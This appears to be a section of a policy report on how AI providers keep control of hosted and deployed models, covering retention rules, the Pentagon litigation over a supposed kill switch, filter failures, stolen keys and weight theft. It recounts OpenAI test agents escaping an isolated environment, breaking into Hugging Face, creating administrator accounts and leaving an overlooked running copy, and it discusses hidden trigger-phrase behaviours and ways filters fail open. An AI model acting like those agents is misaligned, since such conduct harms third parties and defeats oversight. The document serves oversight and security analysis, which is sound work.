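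CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that businesses objected to the rule, partly over European data protection law. Anthropic responded on 1 September by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a plan to let customers hold their own records, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. According to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026), enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers by 23 November.

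*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that where a compulsory copy is stored is a separate question from whether it exists at all. Holding the copy in its own cloud helps a company a good deal if it is worried about Anthropic's staff or a breach at Anthropic, but much less if it must keep certain information for as short a time as possible. Customer storage may also make detection harder if an intruder in the customer's systems can alter the records before anyone analyses them.

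The default retention period for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 is still at least 30 days, but eligible organisations can temporarily use these models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. Live classifiers and the usage rules still apply, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. For these customers, Anthropic has given up the stored records that it called necessary for finding certain attacks. This may be reasonable for vetted organisations with strict legal duties, but Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much detection it loses.

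### Counting what nobody caught

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. The security library Malpedia lists 37 labelled threat actors under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Neither number measures the share of misuse that the companies found, and no outside audit appears to have measured it. A rising count could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

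Outside investigators could help to estimate it with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose that a provider finds a operations in a year, outsiders find b operations that used the same provider's model, and m appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is:

- N = a × b / m

In an invented example, a provider finds 40 operations, outsiders find 20, and 8 are on both lists. The provider has therefore found 40% of the outsiders' cases. If it found the same share of all operations, there were about 100 in total. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, but real searches would not be fully independent. Careless groups are easier for everyone to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Outsiders may also concentrate on activity that the provider cannot see, which would reduce the overlap and make the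 estimate too high.

Planted tests could also measure how much misuse a provider detects. An outside team could open accounts without warning the provider, use them to imitate known kinds of misuse without causing harm, and count how many accounts the provider caught. If the provider caught 18 of 20, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The result would apply only to behaviour like the testers', so it would probably overstate how well the provider detects new methods of misuse.

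Providers could publish the figures needed for both estimates, and several others, without revealing how their detection works:

- how each case came to light, whether through the provider's own systems, a customer's complaint or an outside investigator;
- how many cases found by outsiders the provider already knew about;
- the time from the first harmful request to detection, and from detection to the last account closure;
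- the share of traffic under each retention arrangement, and how many cases came from each;
- results of planted tests, including the misses;
- how many banned users returned, and how many bans the provider reversed on appeal.

The number of reversed bans would help to measure the harm to innocent customers, which threat reports leave out. It would still understate that harm, because some people who are wrongly banned will never appeal. The time from an attacker's first request to detection may be the most useful figure for victims. Anthropic could presumably estimate this time for the espionage campaign from its logs, at least as far back as they go.

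## Court filings and contracts on military use

A developer's control over a model on a classified network depends on the arrangement, and two negotiations in early 2026 made some of the details public. OpenAI published parts of a contract under which it continues to run its safeguards for the Pentagon. Anthropic went to court over the Pentagon's claim that the company might interfere with Claude during a war.

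### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI reached an agreement with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI keeps the models in the cloud and does not install them on devices in the field. It says it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and will run and update the classifiers itself. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers also take part.

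OpenAI wants these controls to enforce three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The contract text it published is looser, allowing "all lawful purposes" and barring the AI from independently controlling weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

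The published clauses of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cover how the Pentagon may use the model. In its own description of the deal, OpenAI says that it alone decides on the filters, but it does not explain whether the Pentagon must approve a new classifier before it goes live, or who prevails if a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI also says that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, and that a later change in the law would not loosen the limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. However, the only policy with a version date in the published text is a weapons directive from January 2023.

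It is hard to know how well the filters could enforce these limits. A request to gather facts about a list of people may look the same whether or not a judge has authorised it, so the cleared staff probably matter more than the classifiers in limiting surveillance. To prevent use in fully autonomous weapons, OpenAI relies partly on running the model in the cloud, arguing that such weapons would need the model on board. That is true of weapons that must work without a connection, but a connected weapon could in principle take instructions from a data centre.

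### Claude on classified networks

OpenAI contrasted its deal with those of other laboratories, which it said had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. The known facts about Claude fit this description. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic trained these models to handle classified material that the ordinary versions might refuse.

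*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the arrangement and lists the undisputed facts. One safeguard on Claude Gov gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic bans certain uses by contract but has no technical means of enforcing the ban.

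| | OpenAI's agreement, as OpenAI describes it | Claude Gov, as the court describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the filters? | OpenAI | No filter can block a request; the one monitor reports nothing to Anthropic |
| Who can change the model's safeguards? | OpenAI | Anthropic can train a new version, which the Pentagon and the cloud company test before use |
| Can the developer see how the model is used? | Cleared staff take part | No |
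| What may the Pentagon do with it? | Anything lawful, with stated limits on surveillance and weapons | Whatever the usage policy allows, which excludes mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |
| How can the developer enforce the limits? | Filters, staff and ending the contract | Only through the contract |

The difference affects how quickly the model's behaviour can change. OpenAI can alter a classifier, perhaps within a day, and a user might notice only that some requests now fail. Claude Gov's remaining restraints are mostly in the weights, so changing them requires delivering a new model, which the customer can test first.

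### The breakdown over permitted uses

For more than a year, the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. It had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons, and that existing law had not been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

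Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic said in December that the military would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

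On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from Pentagon contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Threatening both was odd, since the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal papers followed on 3 March, under two laws, and the Pentagon's offices had 180 days to remove Claude. On the morning of 4 March, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

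### The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law has its own route for appeals. In its reply that month, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during military operations if the company felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes the filing. The argument came from a four-page memo by Michael, who also warned of hidden "backdoors" and of the model deteriorating as Anthropic fed it new data.

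Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, stated under oath that the company has no back door or "kill switch", that its staff cannot log into a military system to change or disable a model, and that they cannot see what military users type. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that he also said any update needs approval from both the government and its cloud provider, AWS. If he is right, the companies and officials who run the servers now have the power to stop Claude, rather than Anthropic.

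In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, because the judges did not want to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during a war. But they told both sides to explain whether, and how, Anthropic can affect its models "before or after" it delivers them or their updates. They also noted that the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for regular updates.

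Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its response of 22 April, states that the company can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment", and that afterwards it cannot access or operate any classifier or monitoring system. The brief also argues that a saboteur would have quietly signed the contract and done the damage later, instead of quarrelling in public. This is a good argument against the idea that Anthropic was planning sabotage, but a weaker answer to the worry that a company with firm principles might openly refuse to help at a bad moment.

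By the hearing on 19 May, the kill switch had become less important. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested leaving aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked instead about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and the prospect that Anthropic would set new red lines.

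### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case. She found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. Claude does not change by itself once it is running, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, because a new version has to replace the old one completely. By then the government had backed away from the claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

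Lin's finding that the fact was undisputed relied on Anthropic's own evidence, which the government did not rebut, and not on a technical inspection. But the Pentagon runs or supervises the networks, and it had good reason to produce a log or an engineer's statement showing remote access if one existed. Its failure to do so is fairly strong evidence that there was no such access. This evidence applies only to the deployments that the court considered, not to the commercial service, which Anthropic had switched off worldwide within hours of the June export order.

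The government's remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Its lawyers argued that the company could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a model before delivering it. Lin replied that nothing in the official record explained why the Pentagon's own tests would fail to catch this. She also pointed out that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a saboteur.

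Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The designation also went beyond section 3252 of the US military code, the law Hegseth had used. Congress defined the risk in that section as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier instead of using Claude.

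### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They applied a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Its definition of a supply chain risk is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

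According to Bot Mutiny, the majority first held that the word "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They did not find that the company had a kill switch. They answered Ramasamy's denial by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

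On the remaining points, the majority gave the Pentagon a good deal of room:

- Hegseth did not have to examine every use of Claude by every contractor in search of a milder measure, and could make "a clean break".
- Any failure to warn Anthropic in advance did no harm, because the company had since put its case and the Pentagon had rejected it.
- Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety is protected speech, but the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

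Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

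Henderson's reading has some support in the law's history. Anthropic's lawyers point out that Congress had in mind a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecommunications firms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words support a different reading. The majority could reply that a law often applies beyond the cases that prompted it, and that Congress wrote "any person" in this law but "adversary" in the older one.

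The two rulings do not formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so the designation she set aside is gone, while the other still keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, preferably by the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant one. Morse's evidence is three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

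### Stopping a copy, shaping the next one and refusing to supply it

A supplier might stop a copy that is already running, change how the next version behaves, or decline to provide a next version. Separating these three actions makes much of the argument clearer.

Anthropic almost certainly cannot stop a copy of its model running in the Pentagon's closed network. Its staff swore to this, the government did not rebut it, and the appeals court upheld the designation without finding otherwise. Very little evidence therefore supports Michael's scenario of a company disabling its software during a battle.

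Anthropic can, however, shape the next version of Claude through training, and could make it refuse more military work, openly or not. The Pentagon and the cloud company protect against this by testing each version before anyone uses it. Such tests should easily catch a model that refuses whole categories of work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Ordinary safeguards caused the refusals and, as far as the record shows, nobody thought them malicious. The incident does lend some practical support to the majority's view of motive, since a blocked request is equally useless to the user whatever the reason.

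Tests are much weaker against a rare, hidden behaviour, which random prompts may never trigger. A developer who wanted to hide something could tie it to a phrase that testers were unlikely to type. The government's worry about secret changes is therefore technically reasonable, but it applies to every developer, including whichever one replaces Anthropic, as the government conceded when it accepted that Claude was no riskier than other models. To single out Anthropic, the government needed a reason to think the company was more likely to make such changes, and the reasons it gave were mostly about the company's conduct in negotiations and in the press.

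The government's account of the designation also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. The Pentagon could forbid this, but not through that designation. If the government seriously expected Claude to plant flaws on Anthropic's behalf, it would presumably want to keep Claude away from that code above all.

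The Pentagon's most reasonable worry is that Anthropic could decline to supply new versions of Claude. A model that never changes stays usable but falls behind quickly, and Anthropic had shown that it would give up a large contract over two restrictions. An early analysis in Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation but granted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability. However, Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a customer that fears losing a supplier can keep a second one ready. Excluding Anthropic also causes the loss of updates that worried the majority, though at a time the Pentagon chooses. Anthropic's lawyers said at the May hearing that the Pentagon could just have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This argument has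 a gap, because stopping purchases would not by itself have removed Claude from other contractors' products, but the Pentagon could have tried using its ordinary powers over subcontractors.

Contract terms can constrain an army without any technical control. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, an officer who wanted an exception would have had to call Anthropic and wait. The software would not have stopped the officer from going ahead, but one who took the contract seriously might still have lost time. The simplest way to avoid that delay would have been not to sign the contract.

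### Vendor control as a safeguard and as a threat

OpenAI presents its continuing control as the main advantage of its agreement. It says that running the filters lets it check for itself that the Pentagon respects the limits. In his memo, Michael treated the same kind of control as an unacceptable danger, though Anthropic turned out not to have it. On paper, OpenAI is much better placed than Anthropic to interfere with an operation. If it tightened a classifier at short notice, or released a faulty one by mistake, the model could stop answering a user in a command centre.

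Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. A filter that the supplier controls looks rather like a veto. The Pentagon may not see it as one because OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", so its filters should block only what the Pentagon has already promised not to do. On this view, the danger depends on how likely a supplier is to use its power as well as on how much power it has. That is a sensible way to think about risk, but it requires the Pentagon to judge the supplier's character, which can change with its management, owners or next negotiation.

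The majority's reading of the 2018 law would probably cover OpenAI too. If motive is irrelevant and training counts as manipulation, then updating a classifier that can deny a request surely does too. The court did not consider OpenAI's agreement, and the Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But the judges accepted a brief justification on both points in Anthropic's case. OpenAI may have been thinking of the risk of being designated itself when it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated and asked it to offer every laboratory the same terms.

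Keeping the supplier out of the network protects an operation from a sudden change, but then nobody outside the government can see whether the military respects the agreed limits. Letting the supplier run the filters provides some outside check and allows quick repairs to the safeguards, but the military then depends on that company's servers and goodwill in the middle of a war. As a compromise, the supplier could write new filters that go live only after the Pentagon has tested them, with the previous version kept ready. According to Ramasamy, Claude's updates already worked in roughly this way.

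## Breaches and faulty changes in shared infrastructure

Most customers of a hosted model cannot test changes before they take effect, because a change to the provider's control plane can reach all of them at once. The Pentagon is an exception, since it can test a new version of Claude before anyone uses it. A control-plane change may come from an engineer doing routine work, an engineer breaking the rules or an intruder with an engineer's login.

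A failure in shared infrastructure can leave the model answering without some of its safeguards, take the service offline or let somebody copy the weights. The operator has very different options for responding to each.

| What happens | Filters around the model | Refusals trained into the model | Logs and account bans | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off, service running | Gone | Remain | Remain, unless the same fault disables them | Restore the filters or stop the service |
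| Service off | Nothing to filter | Remain, but unused | Old records survive | Repair and restart |
| Weights stolen | Absent from the copy | Remain until the thief retrains the copy | None on the copy | Nothing that affects the copy |

Customers notice an outage immediately, and the operator can usually reverse it, but customers may not notice when filters fail or somebody copies the model's weights.

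### How much depends on the filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them suggests what a filter failure would release. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive hacking tasks with its classifiers set to block, and the model made no progress on any task, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, without those classifiers, had the strongest cyber abilities of any model at its release. A fault that switched off Fable 5's cyber classifiers would give the public roughly the cyber abilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted defenders.

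Refusals trained into the weights would still stop some requests. But when Sharma and colleagues ran machine-generated jailbreaks against an earlier Claude model, 86% got past safety training alone, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were also running. Trained refusals would probably deter a casual user, but not someone who knows how to disguise a request.

### Faulty and unauthorised changes

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users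 looked good, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

The fault was in the model's weights, not in an outer filter. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the change took effect within hours of the decision to act. The next day it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours even though that version was still available. These times give a rough idea of how quickly a provider can correct a hosted model.

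Early on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users publicly on the social network X. The change was meant to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its review process, but did not name the person responsible. The company promised to publish its system prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

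Those measures did not prevent another failure two months later. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, and said the update had been live for 16 hours. In both cases, the company said the cause was outside the model's weights. Grok posts its answers publicly, so people could see both failures. A similar change to a model that answers in private would take longer to discover, particularly if it affected only a few subjects.

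The closest known case to a service running with its safeguards off occurred at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's account in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the outside contractors it pays to rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

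The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off blocking and stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received a warning. Vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic says many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. No intruder was involved, and ordinary customers' traffic still passed through the classifiers.

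Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the others from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could do this review only because it had kept the transcripts.

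Anthropic did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that similar faults exist. thezvi (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that when somebody claims to have got round the classifiers, there is a good chance that they found traffic the classifiers never checked rather than a clever jailbreak.

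In 2025, Anthropic had listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate safeguards, but for the contractors, one setting disabled both the classifiers and the record of what they flagged. A single shared component can bring down several hosts in a similar way.

### Stolen keys and cloud logins

An intruder would probably reach a control plane through the login system. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret used to confirm users' identities, and used it to read email at 22 organisations. The breach affected more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that the group had access to some of the accounts for at least six weeks. The State Department discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it had paid extra for.

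The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft could not establish how or when the group got the key, which dated from 2016. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a major outage. Stopping avoided further outages of that kind but left an old key in use, which made a theft more damaging.

A flaw disclosed in September 2025 could have exposed far more organisations. Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that an old part of Entra ID, Microsoft's login service for organisations, did not properly check which organisation a credential belonged to. Mollema concluded that the flaw could have given an attacker administrator rights at almost any organisation using the service, with little trace in the victim's logs. Microsoft fixed it within days of Mollema's report in July and found no evidence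 of abuse, though an attack that leaves few traces is hard to rule out.

There is no publicly documented case of an intruder switching off an AI model's safeguards for every customer. The risk is inferred from other incidents. The Microsoft theft shows that a capable group can forge identities at a major cloud company, and the first Grok incident shows that one person could change a live system prompt without approval. Anthropic's eleven-month gap shows that a missing safeguard can go unnoticed. These weaknesses occurred at different companies, and an intruder would need to find all of them in one place. Even then, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection might remove the safeguards from only one account, because a change affecting every customer would be easier to spot.

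Attackers more often steal a customer's access. Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024 and made the case public in January 2025. According to Microsoft, the group stole keys from several companies that were customers of its Azure OpenAI service, used them to get into the service, and bypassed its safeguards. It then sold access to others, who made harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft cancelled the access it found and obtained a court order to seize a website the group used. The stolen keys let the group misuse those customers' accounts, but did not let it control the filters that protected everyone else.

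The damage from a stolen key depends on which safeguards apply to the account. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks with no biology classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the contractors obtained no weights or customer data. Tom's Hardware relays a Bloomberg report of unauthorised access to Mythos, which may describe the same incident.

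The response was fast, but the access path had already been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from somebody else. The contractors had found an internal route that did not use the public version's filters. Companies need such routes to train and test their models, so strong filters on the public service are weak evidence that the whole system is secure.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

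In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had run them with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be isolated, to measure their hacking ability. The main model was an internal research prototype, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, played a smaller part. Both ran as agents, programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were asked to write working attacks on test software, but some looked for the answers on the internet instead.

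| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in a training run get unintended internet access, and an OpenAI team observes some of the activity around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents misusing an internal software store; on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of the store, and take it offline |
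| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack. According to the statement quoted by OODA Loop (2026), Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and its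 published software was clean.

The agents also tried to alter Hugging Face's software. They changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge a change, but someone closed the request before the change reached a live product. If the change had gone live, it might have affected Hugging Face's users, most of whom had no connection with OpenAI.

Alerts are of limited use if the people who receive them lack the authority or context to stop what caused them. OpenAI's monitoring did raise alerts. In June, the people handling one alert linked it to the test and to the agents' improvised message board, but judged that the test could continue. In early July, staff fixed the known flaws and restarted the tests, but the leaders of incident response had not recognised how the agents had been cooperating. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals.

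The difficulty of the tests had also given the agents a reason to look elsewhere. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal runs, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. During earlier training, the prototype had sometimes received rewards for getting round obstacles in its environment.

On 19 July, in separate test runs, agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's research environment. They also reached credentials for the services that store secrets and manage identities. This is the closest documented case to an attacker entering an AI developer's control plane, though the attackers were the company's own models and the cluster was used for research. OpenAI says customers' data and products were unaffected, but it does not say how many further barriers separated those credentials from the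 systems that run ChatGPT.

Stopping the models took longer than blocking the test. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported shutting down all workloads that used the prototype's family of models and locking down the weights. On 29 July, OpenAI shut down another version that it had missed, which shows that a developer can overlook copies of a model even on its own machines.

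The models were running without the filters, system prompts and automatic reviewers that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later experiment, the production system prompt and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test by more than a factor of 100. An automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiment after it knew what had gone wrong. They suggest that these safeguards restrain the model as well as its users, so a central fault that removed them could allow both to cause harm.

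Two members of Congress cited the incident in a bill on emergency shutdown that they introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Outages and broken filters

On 20 October 2025 a fault at AWS disrupted thousands of websites and apps for about 15 hours. According to AWS's account, two automated processes that maintained internet addresses for a database service in its Virginia region interfered with each other and left one address blank. The database recovered in about three hours, but services that depended on it took much longer. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down along with banks, games and messaging apps. Nobody had attacked AWS, and no model lost its safeguards or weights.

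A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 is more relevant to safety filters, because the component that failed checked whether requests were allowed. Google had released new code for this component region by region, but the faulty part did not run until someone added a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the component everywhere. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but one large region took more than two and a half hours to recover.

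The permission checker failed closed, so requests stopped when it crashed. Google promised to redesign it to fail open, so that requests would still go through if the check broke. Failing open is sensible for a check on usage quotas, but it could be dangerous for a filter against weapons advice. An engineer who applied the usual rules for reliable cloud services to a safety classifier might make the service less safe.

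Microsoft says Azure OpenAI runs prompts and answers through a group of separate classifiers. Its guidance for developers has said that if this filtering system is down or too slow, it fails open, meaning the request still completes without filtering, and the response includes a notice that the filter did not run. A customer can write software to discard unfiltered answers, but has to read the guidance to know that this is necessary. An attacker who learned that a filter fails open would have a reason to try to overload it.

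Suppose a service receives a million requests an hour, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter breaks for half an hour. If the service fails open, about 50 harmful requests reach the model, and only the model's trained refusals can stop them. If it fails closed, about 500,000 requests go unanswered. Failing open would be reasonable if the filter blocks spam, but very hard to defend if it blocks help with biological weapons. The operator cannot apply different rules to different topics during the failure unless another system can still identify the topic.

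The provider could instead send every request to a weaker model until the filter works again. Anthropic already does this with individual requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag. Customers would get worse answers for half an hour instead of none, but the weaker model would need enough spare computing power for all the traffic, and its own filters would have to be working.

Strict filters also cause problems when nothing is broken. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that commercial models' guardrails hindered analysts investigating the July intrusion, so they switched to a Chinese model. Questions about how an attack worked can look much like requests to carry one out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, and the company moved this work to an open-weight model on its own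 machines. A provider that fails closed needs to consider that some of the people it cuts off may be dealing with an emergency.

### Theft of the weights

Once somebody has copied the weights, the developer cannot update, monitor or disable the copy, though the developer can still improve the original service and help victims. The thief still needs suitable chips to run a large model. A thief who cannot afford many could use the model for a few valuable attacks, but could not offer it to millions of people.

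*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the US research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop. The budgets below are the report's rough guide to what each kind of attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
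| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing staff, breaking in physically and tampering with hardware. They recommended keeping the weights in as few places as possible, limiting who can reach them and hardening the software employees use to work with them. They thought the highest level of security would take years of further work and help from national security agencies.

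The best recent evidence of a leading developer's security is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown flaws. This roughly meets level 3 on RAND's scale for outsiders but falls short of it for insiders. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop the attackers it excludes. It knows its own systems much better than its rivals', but no other developer appears to have published evidence that contradicts this claim.

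Anthropic lists ten controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys and limits on how much data can leave the network. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of them, without identifying which six. Hiding known weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

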